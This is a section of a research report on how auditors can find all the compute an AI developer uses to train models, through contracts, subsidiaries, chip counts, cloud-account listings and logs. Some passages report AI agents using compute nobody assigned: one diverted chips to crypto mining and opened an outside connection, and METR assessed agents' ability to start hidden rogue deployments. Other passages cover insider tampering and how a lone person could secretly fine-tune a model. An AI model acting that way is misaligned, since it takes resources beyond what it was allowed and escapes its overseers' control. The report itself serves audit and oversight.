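A separate contract leaves a purchase order, invoices, and usage records at the provider. If the team moved model weights to the rented machines, the developer's network should also have a record of a large outgoing transfer. Anthropic built software, which Forlini describes as a proprietary orchestration layer, to decide which workloads run on which chips and at which provider. An auditor could compare the providers listed in its settings with the contracts. The settings would not include a rented cluster that a team used without connecting it to the software.

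An auditor shown only the main company's central contracts might never see the contract with the reseller. Asking the large providers about accounts in the developer's name might not help, because their customer is the reseller. The auditor would need the reseller's customer list, or at least the account numbers behind each invoice, to connect the payment with the machines.

An auditor who traces compute through payments can miss some of it, because companies do not settle every obligation in cash. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes loans from Amazon that Anthropic can repay in cash or, if Amazon chooses, by reducing what Amazon owes it under other agreements. Companies can settle compute bills in the same way, or with promotional credits. The bank statement then shows a smaller payment or none, so the auditor has to find the capacity from the full invoice,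 before credits and offsets.

Public filings cannot fill these gaps, even for very large contracts, because they are written for investors. In late May the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that the agreements were part of its ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. None of SpaceX's filings since its June share prospectus names Anthropic. Its third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue to "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's securities filings. Neither omission suggests wrongdoing, but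 an auditor who relied on the supplier's filings would have missed both relationships.

### Subsidiaries, parents and sister companies

Another company in the same group may own the hardware or sign the cloud contract. It may pay the bills itself, or charge the developer for the developer's share of them. Staff often work for both companies under a single login system, so an engineer employed by one can run jobs on the other's machines without any special arrangement.

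Corporate groups set up separate companies to comply with local tax or data laws, to keep an acquired business intact, or to borrow money. Lenders often prefer the assets behind a loan to sit in a company with no other debts. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged a deal in which a special-purpose company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* says the chips would reportedly go to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and that the parties reportedly meant to keep the deal off balance sheet. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the deal's roughly $35 billion of debt from the filings of four other companies. Anthropic leases the chips regardless of who has to consolidate the special-purpose company under accounting rules.

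A developer's compute may belong to its parent company when only the developer has hired the auditor. Google DeepMind, for example, develops its models on its parent's infrastructure. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at a site called Colossus II while renting capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Audits of Grok and Claude might both need records from that site, and each auditor would have to know which machines each company was using. With short contracts, that allocation may have changed several times during the audit period.

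Dealings between companies in the same group leave records such as service agreements, internal invoices, tax documents that justify the prices, and a chart of who owns whom. But the group's published accounts omit some of these dealings by design. Suppose a subsidiary rents a cluster from a cloud company for $8 million and charges its parent $10 million to use it. The parent records a $10 million expense and the subsidiary records $10 million of revenue. When accountants combine the two sets of books, they cancel these amounts because both companies belong to the same group. Only the $8 million paid to the cloud company remains, as part of a much larger total for computing costs.

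An auditor with only the parent's own books would see a payment to the subsidiary but not the cloud provider's name. If the subsidiary did not charge for the cluster, there would be no payment. The auditor needs each group company's ledger, before the accountants combine them, and a list of the cloud contracts each company has signed. The developer may have no power to provide either for a sister company owned by the same parent, in which case the auditor would need the parent's agreement.

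### A partner or contractor that holds the weights

In the last arrangement, the developer gives a partner the model's weights for an ordinary business reason, and nothing is hidden from the developer. A cloud company may host the model for its own customers, a research partner may study it, or a contractor may adapt it for a particular client. The partner usually owns or rents the machines and its staff hold the credentials, but either side may pay.

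These relationships overlap with the ones already described. According to Zinner, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models for their own use or products. An auditor who lists one of them only as a chip supplier might request Anthropic's bills but never ask whether that company also holds a copy of the weights. It would be safer to ask every counterparty what compute it supplies and whether it has ever held or trained the weights.

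The developer mainly has the licence or work contract and a record that it sent the weights. The partner has the rest of the evidence, including the logs of any further training. An auditor with only the developer's records could confirm that a contractor received a checkpoint in March and returned a modified one in May, but could not determine what the contractor did in between. The contract may give the developer a right to inspect the contractor's logs, in which case the auditor can ask the developer to use it. Without that right, the auditor depends on the contractor's willingness to help.

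A checkpoint that a partner returns passes through the developer's systems, where the auditor can ask for the training record that should accompany it. A partner that serves the model directly to users does not need to return anything, so the auditor would need the partner's records even if the developer's own were perfect.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

The best-documented case of chips that an outside count could not find involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. The case concerns US restrictions on sending advanced chips to China, and nobody has alleged that Megaspeed planted a secret loyalty in a model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's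 sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving some 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

The gap does not prove that anyone smuggled chips. Some could have been in storage, in transit or awaiting installation, and the two counts may have covered different dates. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. But a gap of 50,000 chips is too large for an auditor to attribute to delays without seeing delivery papers.

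US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and carried out an in-person check at the company with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the US Justice Department was still leading a criminal investigation in November 2026, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

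Megaspeed replied that it had cooperated with US inspections and takes export control laws seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) adds that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. Megaspeed also welcomed "appropriate scrutiny", according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The lawyers could resolve the discrepancy if they begin with the import records and trace each serial number to a machine, a sale or a warehouse, rather than repeating Nvidia's count of the chips at the company's known sites.

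A completeness check of the kind described earlier, starting from imports, revealed the discrepancy. Using imports also helped because Megaspeed reportedly bought from another company, Aivres, as well as from Nvidia, so Nvidia's sales records alone might have given too low a total.

A second case shows the value of asking whether a buyer could use what it bought. US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, this company lacked the capacity to store or use the quantities it ordered. The allegations are unproven, and the company does not appear to be Megaspeed. An auditor could likewise ask why a subsidiary with no AI researchers has rented a cluster, or why a contractor has bought far more chip-hours than its contract requires.

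These comparisons work best on large quantities. The 50,000 chips are 2,500 times as many as the 20 that could run the fine-tuning job described earlier. In another case Epoch AI mentions, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but a 20-chip order probably wouldn't be. Export investigators also care about where a chip is and who is using it, so they can close a case when they find it in a permitted data centre. Training auditors also need to know what jobs the chips ran, and even a full count of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips wouldn't show that.

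### What financial auditors do about groups and related parties

Financial auditors have standard procedures for businesses spread over many companies. The main one is ISA 600, an international auditing standard whose current version applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023. A group auditor divides the group into components, which can be companies, business units or activities, and takes responsibility for the opinion on the whole group. Other auditors, called component auditors, may do the work on some components, but the group auditor directs and reviews it. The group auditor must also evaluate whether the combined accounts include every company that belongs in them.

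Another standard, ISA 550, covers related parties. Broadly, these are people and companies that control or significantly influence the audited business, companies that it controls, and companies under the same control. The auditor asks management for a list of related parties, then looks for missing names in records such as bank confirmations and board minutes. When the auditor finds a significant transaction outside the normal course of business, they must ask about its nature and whether a related party was involved. If one was, the auditor reads the contract and considers whether the business reason, or the lack of one, suggests fraud.

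ISA 600's division of work would suit a developer with many suppliers. A lead auditor could treat each large site or cloud organisation as a component and send specialists to examine it under common instructions. But component auditors answer to the lead auditor, and the accountant who already checks a cloud company's security works for the cloud company. The developer would need to negotiate access for the lead auditor's team, or persuade the provider to let its accountant do the extra work.

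Both standards also leave out some of the companies that matter. ISA 600 covers the group whose accounts the auditor is examining, which usually excludes resellers, contractors and a parent's other subsidiaries. ISA 550 brings in many sister companies, and its guidance recognises that a business may in substance control a special-purpose company without owning any of its shares. But identifying a related party does not give the auditor a right to read its job logs. A financial auditor can often check the contract and the payment instead, but job logs are the evidence a training auditor most needs.

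The test of influence is a poor fit too. International accounting rules presume that an investor with at least 20% of the votes has significant influence, but a smaller investor can have it through other connections. Zinner reports that agreements limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, and that their recent purchases were of non-voting shares. An auditor would have to examine the financing and supply contracts to decide whether either company was a related party. A cloud company with no stake in the developer can also host an unlisted cluster.

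Transactions outside the normal course of business are harder to spot in an AI developer's accounts than in a manufacturer's, because renting compute is part of an AI developer's normal business. SpaceX described agreements worth $1.25 billion a month as "ordinary course", though under a different set of rules. A small cloud rental would look even more routine.

The most serious mismatch is size, because financial auditors concentrate on errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. A common starting point for this threshold, called materiality, is about 0.5% to 1% of revenue. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, 0.5% would be $85 million. ISA 600 requires the group auditor to set lower thresholds for individual components, because many small errors can add up, but these could still be tens of millions of dollars. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour,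 the 42-chip-hour run described earlier would cost $126, and twenty attempts would cost about $2,500. More than 600,000 such runs would together cost less than $85 million.

The auditor of a model's training therefore has to keep the procedures but replace the threshold. Instead of related parties, the developer could list its compute counterparties, meaning every company that supplied it with computing capacity during the audit period, held its weights, or shared staff or logins with it. The auditor would ask the business reason for each relationship, whatever it cost. A bill for a few hundred dollars would deserve attention if the team behind it had access to the weights and no reason to train a model, and might be more concerning than a billion-dollar bill fully matched by job logs. As with the register of reachable resources, the auditor could begin with the teams and partners that can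 obtain the weights.

ISA 550's procedure for related parties that management did not disclose could work in a compute audit almost unchanged. An auditor who finds such a party must have management identify every transaction with it, ask why the company's controls missed it, and reconsider whether there are others. An auditor who finds an unlisted reseller could likewise get the reseller's full account history, find out how the purchase avoided the central inventory, and search for other purchases made the same way. This makes the discovery useful even if the account turns out to be harmless.

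Financial auditors also ask management to sign a statement that it has disclosed all the related parties it knows of. A similar statement about compute would make it harder for executives to excuse leaving out a contract they had approved. It would do much less to reveal an account that an engineer had opened without telling them.

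## What could a single employee or an AI agent reach?

A developer can give the auditor an honest but incomplete list of its compute, because it may not know every account its staff use. Somebody with authority has usually approved company-level arrangements such as signing a lease, setting up a subsidiary or sharing the weights, but an engineer can rent a few chips with a personal card without anyone's approval. Brundage and colleagues observe that gaps in what a company reports about its compute could mean that it is trying to mislead its auditors or does not fully understand its own activities.

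One person can also afford the run. The earlier estimate of $126 for a 42-chip-hour run assumed $3 per chip-hour, and recent prices suggest that this is on the high side. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) put the market rate for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about $2 an hour in December 2025. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), researchers trained 108 small add-ons for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. That took 369 chip-hours and cost about $1,000 at Amazon's prices, or $2.75 per chip-hour. All the rented computing for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), including pilot runs and follow-up experiments, took 109 hours on consumer graphics cards and cost $88.60.

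Those were small models, but larger ones don't necessarily need many chips. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) cites a method that compresses the frozen weights so that a single 48-gigabyte chip can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in about a day. Lamerton and Roger also used small add-ons to train the secret loyalty into their small models, although a frontier model might need more work.

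Heavy reinforcement learning would probably be harder for a single employee or an AI agent to do unnoticed. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports one run, on a model with 397 billion parameters, that used 512 chips for about five days. That is about 61,440 chip-hours, which would cost around $123,000 at $2 each. Cloud providers usually limit how many chips a new customer can rent, so a run of that size would probably require a negotiated contract, and more people would know about it.

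### Where one person could find capacity

To change the developer's model, a person needs chips, a copy of the weights, and a way to deploy the changed model to users. Renting the chips is the easiest of the three. The difficulty of the other two depends on where the computing capacity comes from.

| Source of capacity | What the person would also need | Control that normally stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
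| Personal cloud account | The weights, and a way to put the result back | Limits on who can copy weights out, and approval of each release |
| Team account opened outside central purchasing | A way to put the result back, and the weights if the team may not already move them | Purchasing rules, expense approval and approval of each release |
| Research credits | The weights, and a way to put the result back | Limits on copying weights, and the grant's conditions |
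| Another company's fine-tuning service | A model that the service accepts, and a way to put the result back | The service's restriction to models it already hosts, and approval of each release |
| Stolen or borrowed credentials | Possibly only a way to put the result back, if the login opens a cluster that holds the weights | Login checks, credentials that expire quickly, and approval of each release |

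Team accounts are the most likely to have an innocent explanation. For example, an engineer tired of waiting in a queue might open an account online, put it on a company card and file an expense claim. The auditor should still take such accounts seriously, because the team may have had permission to move the weights there, and a limit on copying would not have stopped an authorized transfer.

Research credits are free chip-hours that a cloud provider or grant programme gives a researcher, so the developer's finance team never sees an invoice. But the researcher's application and the provider's usage metering both leave records outside the developer.

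Fine-tuning services remove the need to own chips and much of the need for expertise. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell fine-tuning as a managed service, according to *ALTO* (2026). Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, opened its *Tinker* service to everyone in December 2025, with no waiting list (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tinker can fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and lets customers save copies of the model during a run.

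An employee could not normally use a cloud fine-tuning service to train a developer's unreleased weights, because the service trains only models it already hosts. Some developers let a cloud company offer fine-tuning of their models, but the customer gets a private variant, and the model that other users get does not change. The risk is greater for a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone can train them. The main remaining safeguard is then the approval of each release.

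Weights leaving the company are easier to spot than a result coming back, because they are much larger. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, whereas an add-on, according to the survey of Llama models, is often only a few megabytes. To detect results coming back, an auditor should therefore rely on the record of who approved each released version and what went into it.

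### METR's stolen key

In March 2026 a thief used about $600,000 worth of AI credits belonging to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, over three weeks before anyone there noticed. According to METR's own report, published in August (METR, 2026), one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud. The machine held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer. An API key is a password that lets software send requests to a model. A flaw in the researcher's app switched off the login page, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days, and the attacker took the key.

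METR gives three reasons why it missed the usage:

- Its staff were used to large volumes of requests and to odd error messages, because they run big evaluations and test models before release.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a rate limit.
- The developer had granted the credits for free, so there was no bill to act as a ceiling, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

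A paying customer would probably have found out sooner. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico that usually paid about $180 a month for Google's models. Somebody used their stolen key for two days in February, and the $82,000 bill made the theft obvious.

The METR theft involved only inference (running a finished model to get answers) on models that were already public. The key could not have been used to train a model or given access to anyone's model weights, so the case is evidence of weak usage accounting, not of hidden training. METR also found no sign that the attacker reached sensitive data.

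The case is still relevant to an audit of compute. The credits were worth as much as 4,800 fine-tuning runs at $126 each. Staff at an AI developer are also used to heavy, irregular usage, and often don't pay for their chips. The machine was a personal one that a researcher had used for ordinary work, and it held the organisation's key. A list of METR's own infrastructure would probably have omitted it, even if nobody lied.

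METR traced the usage to the machine once it realised that no evaluation explained the increase. It has since added spending alerts where it can and tightened its rules on putting METR credentials or data on equipment it does not run.

### Insiders who changed a model or its training

AI companies have publicly blamed individual insiders for tampering on several occasions. Two of these cases involve xAI's chatbot, Grok, and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed this to an employee who had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

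In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users on Musk's social network. xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2025). It also said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, and promised more checks (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

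If xAI's explanations are right, a single employee was able, on two occasions, to change what a widely used model told the public about politics. That makes the lone-insider scenario credible. But editing a prompt takes no training compute, so a perfect inventory of clusters would not have helped. Users also noticed both changes quickly because the changes affected many ordinary conversations. A secret loyalty that affected only a narrow set of conversations would be harder to notice.

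In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. ByteDance said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the intern had disrupted a research project in the commercial technology team but had not affected its large models. It also called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars seriously exaggerated, according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*.

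*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampering with AI models, cites the case as evidence that even junior insiders could threaten a model, but cautions that details are scarce. The intern appears to have worked on ByteDance's own systems. That would be an undeclared use of declared compute, which job logs and code history have a fair chance of revealing.

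*AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including hardware designs and training software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. It adds that some developers have committed to protecting weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

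None of these insiders is known to have fine-tuned a company's model on an outside account, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The tampering at xAI was discovered because it had visible effects, and a small fine-tuning run that worked as intended might have no visible effects.

### AI agents that start their own jobs

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. An agent with permission to use a cluster can start a training job there. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a developer's internal models also increase the threat from human insiders, since a person with an agent needs less time and skill to do the same damage.

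Agents already have the skills to run the training. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out training tasks on up to four chips and worked on a small cluster of four machines. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight chips each and asked them to turn a raw model with 4 billion parameters into a useful general assistant. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided what to try next, with no research advice from people. In 104 hours they ran 500 jobs and raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version its developer released. The campaign cost about $12,000.

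The experiment shows what agents can do, but Zhou and colleagues had given them permission to do all this, so it doesn't show what they would do unasked. An auditor could trace the agents' work because they reached the chips through one command, and the system recorded every request, every result and the earlier checkpoints each checkpoint came from. A developer with this setup could tell an auditor more about its agents' training runs than about many of its engineers' experiments.

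Agents have also used compute for purposes that nobody gave them. *Let It Flow* (2025), from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent that, during training, diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. Neither the prompts nor the tasks called for this. The first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall, and the team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. It identified the agent by matching the times of the firewall alerts with its own training records. The chips were on the team's own list throughout, but the team learned how they were being used only because of a record from another part of the business.

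METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

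METR was judging what was plausible and did not report finding such a deployment. A rogue deployment would use compute that no human had declared, but it need not involve training. The companies could redact information and could have left the exercise without METR disclosing it. METR expected agents to become more capable of sustaining such deployments within months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion may already be out of date. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

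The finding depends on somebody investigating, and a regular audit is one way to make sure that happens. The auditor should ask for a list of the agents that can start jobs or rent capacity, with the credentials each one uses and the person responsible for it. If agents share their users' logins, an agent's run will appear in the job log under the name of an engineer who may not know about it. Separate logins for agents would prevent this.

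### Should an auditor examine employees' own accounts?

An auditor who searched employees' personal accounts to rule them out could see medical documents, family photographs, job applications or messages to journalists, and nearly all employees have done nothing to justify the search. A dishonest employee could also show the auditor one account and hide another.

The law may also forbid searching employees' personal accounts. California's *Labor Code section 980* bars employers from requiring or requesting that employees disclose passwords for their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence or, with limited exceptions, divulge any of it. The statute's definition of social media includes "online services or accounts", which on a plain reading covers a personal cloud account. Employers cannot punish anyone for refusing, according to *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media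 Account*, a guide from CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, so a routine search of their employees' accounts would be legally risky even if the auditor made the request.

Investigations are an exception. According to the law firm Hunton, an employer may request personal social media that it reasonably believes to be relevant to an investigation of employee misconduct or lawbreaking, provided it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. An employer can therefore make a request based on specific evidence, but probably can't ask all staff for their social media without it.

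Signed declarations are less intrusive because they concern the company's property rather than the employee's private life. Asking for a list of personal accounts might itself break the rule, but the developer could instead have employees declare whether they have ever put its weights, code or credentials on equipment it does not manage. This would probably reveal many forgotten or well-meant arrangements, like that of the METR researcher. Someone planting a secret loyalty would lie, although the false declaration would make it easier to discipline them later.

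Expense records belong to the company, so checking them raises fewer privacy concerns. They can reveal team accounts and personal accounts that an employee expensed, but not free credits or bills the employee paid privately. Few people planning something improper would file a claim for $126.

Controlling who can copy the weights is the most effective measure because it works even against people who lie. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, of whom 80 can copy the weights out. If the access records are accurate, the other 3,920 could not fine-tune the model on a personal account without help, so the auditor has little reason to ask about their accounts. The same limits apply to AI agents, which have no personal privacy to protect.

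For the remaining 80, the auditor can start with the company's logs of who copied a checkpoint, when and to where. If the logs show a copy going to an address nobody can explain, the developer has grounds for a misconduct investigation and, under California's exception, may be able to ask the employee who made the copy about the account. The auditor could require this investigation before signing off the list.

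## How can an auditor build the inventory from the developer's own records?

A developer will usually give the auditor an inventory of its clusters and cloud accounts. To test whether this list is complete, the auditor starts from a source outside it and checks that each item there appears on the list. *The audit of assertions*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, gives the example of picking machines on a factory floor and looking them up in the asset register.

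Suppose a developer's inventory has 160 cloud accounts. The auditor selects 40, asks to see each one, and finds that all 40 exist. The auditor then takes 40 payments to cloud companies from the bank statements and looks for the account behind each. Thirty-eight lead to accounts in the inventory, and one is for video conferencing. The last paid for a weekend's use of 16 chips on an unlisted account, which the auditor would not have found by checking the other 120 accounts in the inventory.

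The source also has to be independent. If the finance department copied its list of accounts from the IT department's inventory, the list will omit any account the inventory missed. The auditor should ask how each list was compiled and prefer records that somebody had a separate reason to keep, such as a supplier's bill.

The developer's records may have gaps. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or the company's controls over them. To check a file of invoices, the auditor can compare its total with the computing costs in the ledger, then compare the payments in the ledger with the bank statements.

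### Payments, contracts and credits

Financial auditors use a procedure called the search for unrecorded liabilities to find bills that a company has left out of its books. McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a textbook chapter, lists the usual steps. The auditor asks management how it catches late bills, then examines large payments made shortly after the year end to see whether they relate to the earlier period. The auditor also looks through purchase orders, delivery reports and invoices that nobody has matched with each other, compares suppliers' monthly statements with the company's records, and writes to suppliers, even those with small or zero balances.

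In a compute audit, a supplier with a zero balance still matters because it may have provided free credits or billed another company in the group. Focusing on large payments is less useful, since a fine-tuning run might cost $126. The PCAOB standard allows auditors to test every item when they can automate the procedure, and a computer can easily search a whole ledger for the names of several hundred cloud companies and resellers.

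The auditor has to keep checking bills and payments for some time after the audit period ends. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bills customers the month after they close an account. If a team used an account from 28 to 30 December and then closed it, the bill would arrive in January and the developer might pay it in February. AWS also keeps invoicing for reserved capacity until the reservation expires, even if the customer has closed the account. An unfamiliar account number on an invoice may therefore belong to an account that no longer exists.

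Prepayments can make heavy compute use hard to see in monthly invoices. A developer that pays $3 million in January for a year of capacity may receive very small invoices for the following 11 months. The auditor should find each prepayment on the balance sheet and establish which accounts drew on it, and when.

Leases are the best source for whole clusters and data centres, because they usually give an address, a start date and the amount of space, power or equipment. The auditor has to look for short leases among the rental expenses, since companies can keep them off the balance sheet. ACCA suggests a similar search of the repairs account for purchases the company should have recorded as assets. In a compute audit, that account might also contain a repair bill for servers at an address missing from the inventory.

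The auditor should search expense claims and company card statements for small chip-rental companies as well as the large providers. A card statement may give only the name of a payment processor.

Procurement records may miss anything the company obtained for free. *Asset management*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives free cloud services as an example. For research credits, the auditor can look for the application, the award letter and the provider's statement of how many credits the researcher has used. The developer may have none of these records if the researcher applied as an individual.

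### Chips and serial numbers

For chips that the developer owns, the auditor can check the register with a simple sum:

opening count + deliveries − disposals = closing count

Suppose a developer began the year with 10,000 chips, received 2,400 and disposed of 150. Its register should list 12,250. If it lists only 12,226, then 24 chips are missing. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so the gap could be three servers, enough for the 20-chip run described earlier.

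The auditor should take deliveries from carriers' receipts and disposals from buyers' or recyclers' paperwork, not from the register. Warranty replacements need care because the new chip arrives with a new serial number and the failed one should go back to the seller. If the failed chip did not go back, the developer may have repaired or stored it.

Errors can cancel out in a total. If one site's register omits 24 chips and another's still lists 24 that left months ago, the total will be correct. Matching serial numbers reveals both errors. The auditor can also repeat ACCA's factory test by picking chips in the data hall and looking up their serial numbers in the register. Neither check helps with rented chips, because the developer may never learn their serial numbers.

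### What a cloud administrator can list

Large cloud providers let a customer group its accounts under one organisation, and an administrator can then list them. This list is the closest thing an auditor has to a ready-made inventory, but it includes only the accounts somebody has added to the organisation. The details differ between providers.

An AWS administrator can export a spreadsheet of each account in an organisation, showing its number, name, email address, current state and joining date, and whether the organisation created or invited it. The administrator must use the organisation's management account or have delegated powers. The export omits standalone accounts, which do not belong to an organisation. According to AWS, a member account can leave the organisation if it has the information it needs to operate alone.

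Even a genuine list can be incomplete. AWS's manual page *list-accounts* warns that the command, which returns accounts in batches, occasionally returns an empty batch even though more accounts remain. Someone who stops at the first empty batch would accidentally leave accounts off the list. The auditor should watch the administrator run the command, or check that the script continues until the system signals that no batches remain.

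Google Cloud divides a customer's resources into projects. According to Google Cloud, everyone with an account in the company's domain can create projects and billing accounts by default, and these appear under the organisation even if the person who created them cannot see it. This makes them easier for an auditor to find, but projects that predate the organisation are listed under "No organization" until somebody moves them. Google Cloud's *Manage projects and billing in your organization* explains how to list the organisation's billing accounts, which the auditor can compare with the invoices in the ledger. An active billing account with no matching invoice suggests that credits or another payer covered the cost.

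An administrator's exported list of the developer's Microsoft Azure subscriptions may be incomplete. Even a Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in a company's user directory, may not have access to all of them. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting that lets a Global Administrator see every subscription in that directory. Azure logs each use of the setting, so an auditor can confirm that the administrator turned it on before exporting the list.

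A company can have several directories, which Microsoft calls tenants, and the setting works in only one at a time. Microsoft has a tool that looks for other tenants connected to a company through guest logins, shared applications or billing. Dadzie (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance*, gives the example of a company that discovers its billing account is paying for an Azure subscription in another tenant. An auditor could use such a lead to find an account missing from the main directory.

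Microsoft cautions that the tool "isn't an authoritative inventory" of the tenants a company owns. Many of the tenants it finds will belong to customers or suppliers, and it cannot find a tenant that has left none of these connections. It also gives activity only as orders of magnitude, so the auditor could not use it to reconcile chip-hours. Petri's *Microsoft Launches Entra Tenant Governance for Multi-Tenant Security and Oversight* reports that Microsoft has officially launched the product and improved its tenant discovery since the preview.

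### Logins, domains and certificates

Single sign-on lets employees open many services with one company login. Its records show who used which service and when, including free services that never produced an invoice. They leave out any service that an employee created a separate password for.

Some of those separate logins still use a company email address. If an administrator registers the company's domain with Google, Google will list the accounts created with addresses in that domain. The administrator can then compare them with the staff directory. In an example from Google Cloud, one account belongs to a former employee who could still use it to reach company resources or run up company expenses. The search works only for exact domains. Google Cloud's *Migrate consumer accounts* explains that registering example.com will not reveal an account at corp.example.com, so the auditor needs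 a list of every domain and subdomain the company uses for email.

A private Gmail address has no visible link to the company. Google Cloud says there is no systematic way to find Gmail accounts used for work, apart from reviewing existing access permissions. For a training audit, the most important permissions are for storage that holds model weights. The auditor can list everyone who had access to that storage during the period and ask about each outside address.

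The auditor can also look for emails from cloud providers. AWS emails a confirmation to the account's main address when a customer closes an account, and other providers may do the same. If the address belongs to the company, its mail server will probably have a record. The sender, recipient and date are enough to follow up, so the auditor doesn't need to read the messages.

Many companies issue digital certificates that let a server prove its identity to other systems, and NCSC recommends using the records of who and what received them to identify systems. A server that has a certificate but no entry in the inventory needs explaining. These records could miss a rented machine that never connects to the company's systems, because it would not need a certificate.

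### Network and job logs

Outbound network logs record connections from the developer's network to outside computers. They can reveal a cloud account that wasn't paid for through the developer, if someone connected to it from the office or one of the developer's clusters. What an auditor can learn depends on what the firewall records. Microsoft's *How Cloud Discovery works* gives the example of a Cisco firewall whose standard log includes the destination's IP address but not the user's name, the web address or the amount of data uploaded. An auditor with that log might see a connection to Amazon but could not tell who made it or whether they uploaded a small file or a model.

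Software can search the logs for known services. Microsoft sells a tool that compares the logs with a catalogue of over 31,000 cloud applications, but by default it cannot detect applications outside it. A new chip-rental company might be missing from the catalogue.

An unlisted account at a provider the developer already uses may be harder to spot than one at an unfamiliar provider, because its traffic goes to addresses similar to those of the listed accounts. The full web address can sometimes distinguish them. Microsoft had a feature for this kind of search that worked only with logs that recorded web addresses, but it planned to withdraw the feature at the end of 2025.

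The auditor may not be able to spot copied weights by the size of a transfer either. Copying 200 gigabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes. If the developer moves a petabyte a day between its own sites and providers, the copy is 0.02% of that day's traffic. The auditor will do better to list the destinations that received data from machines holding weights and compare that list with the inventory.

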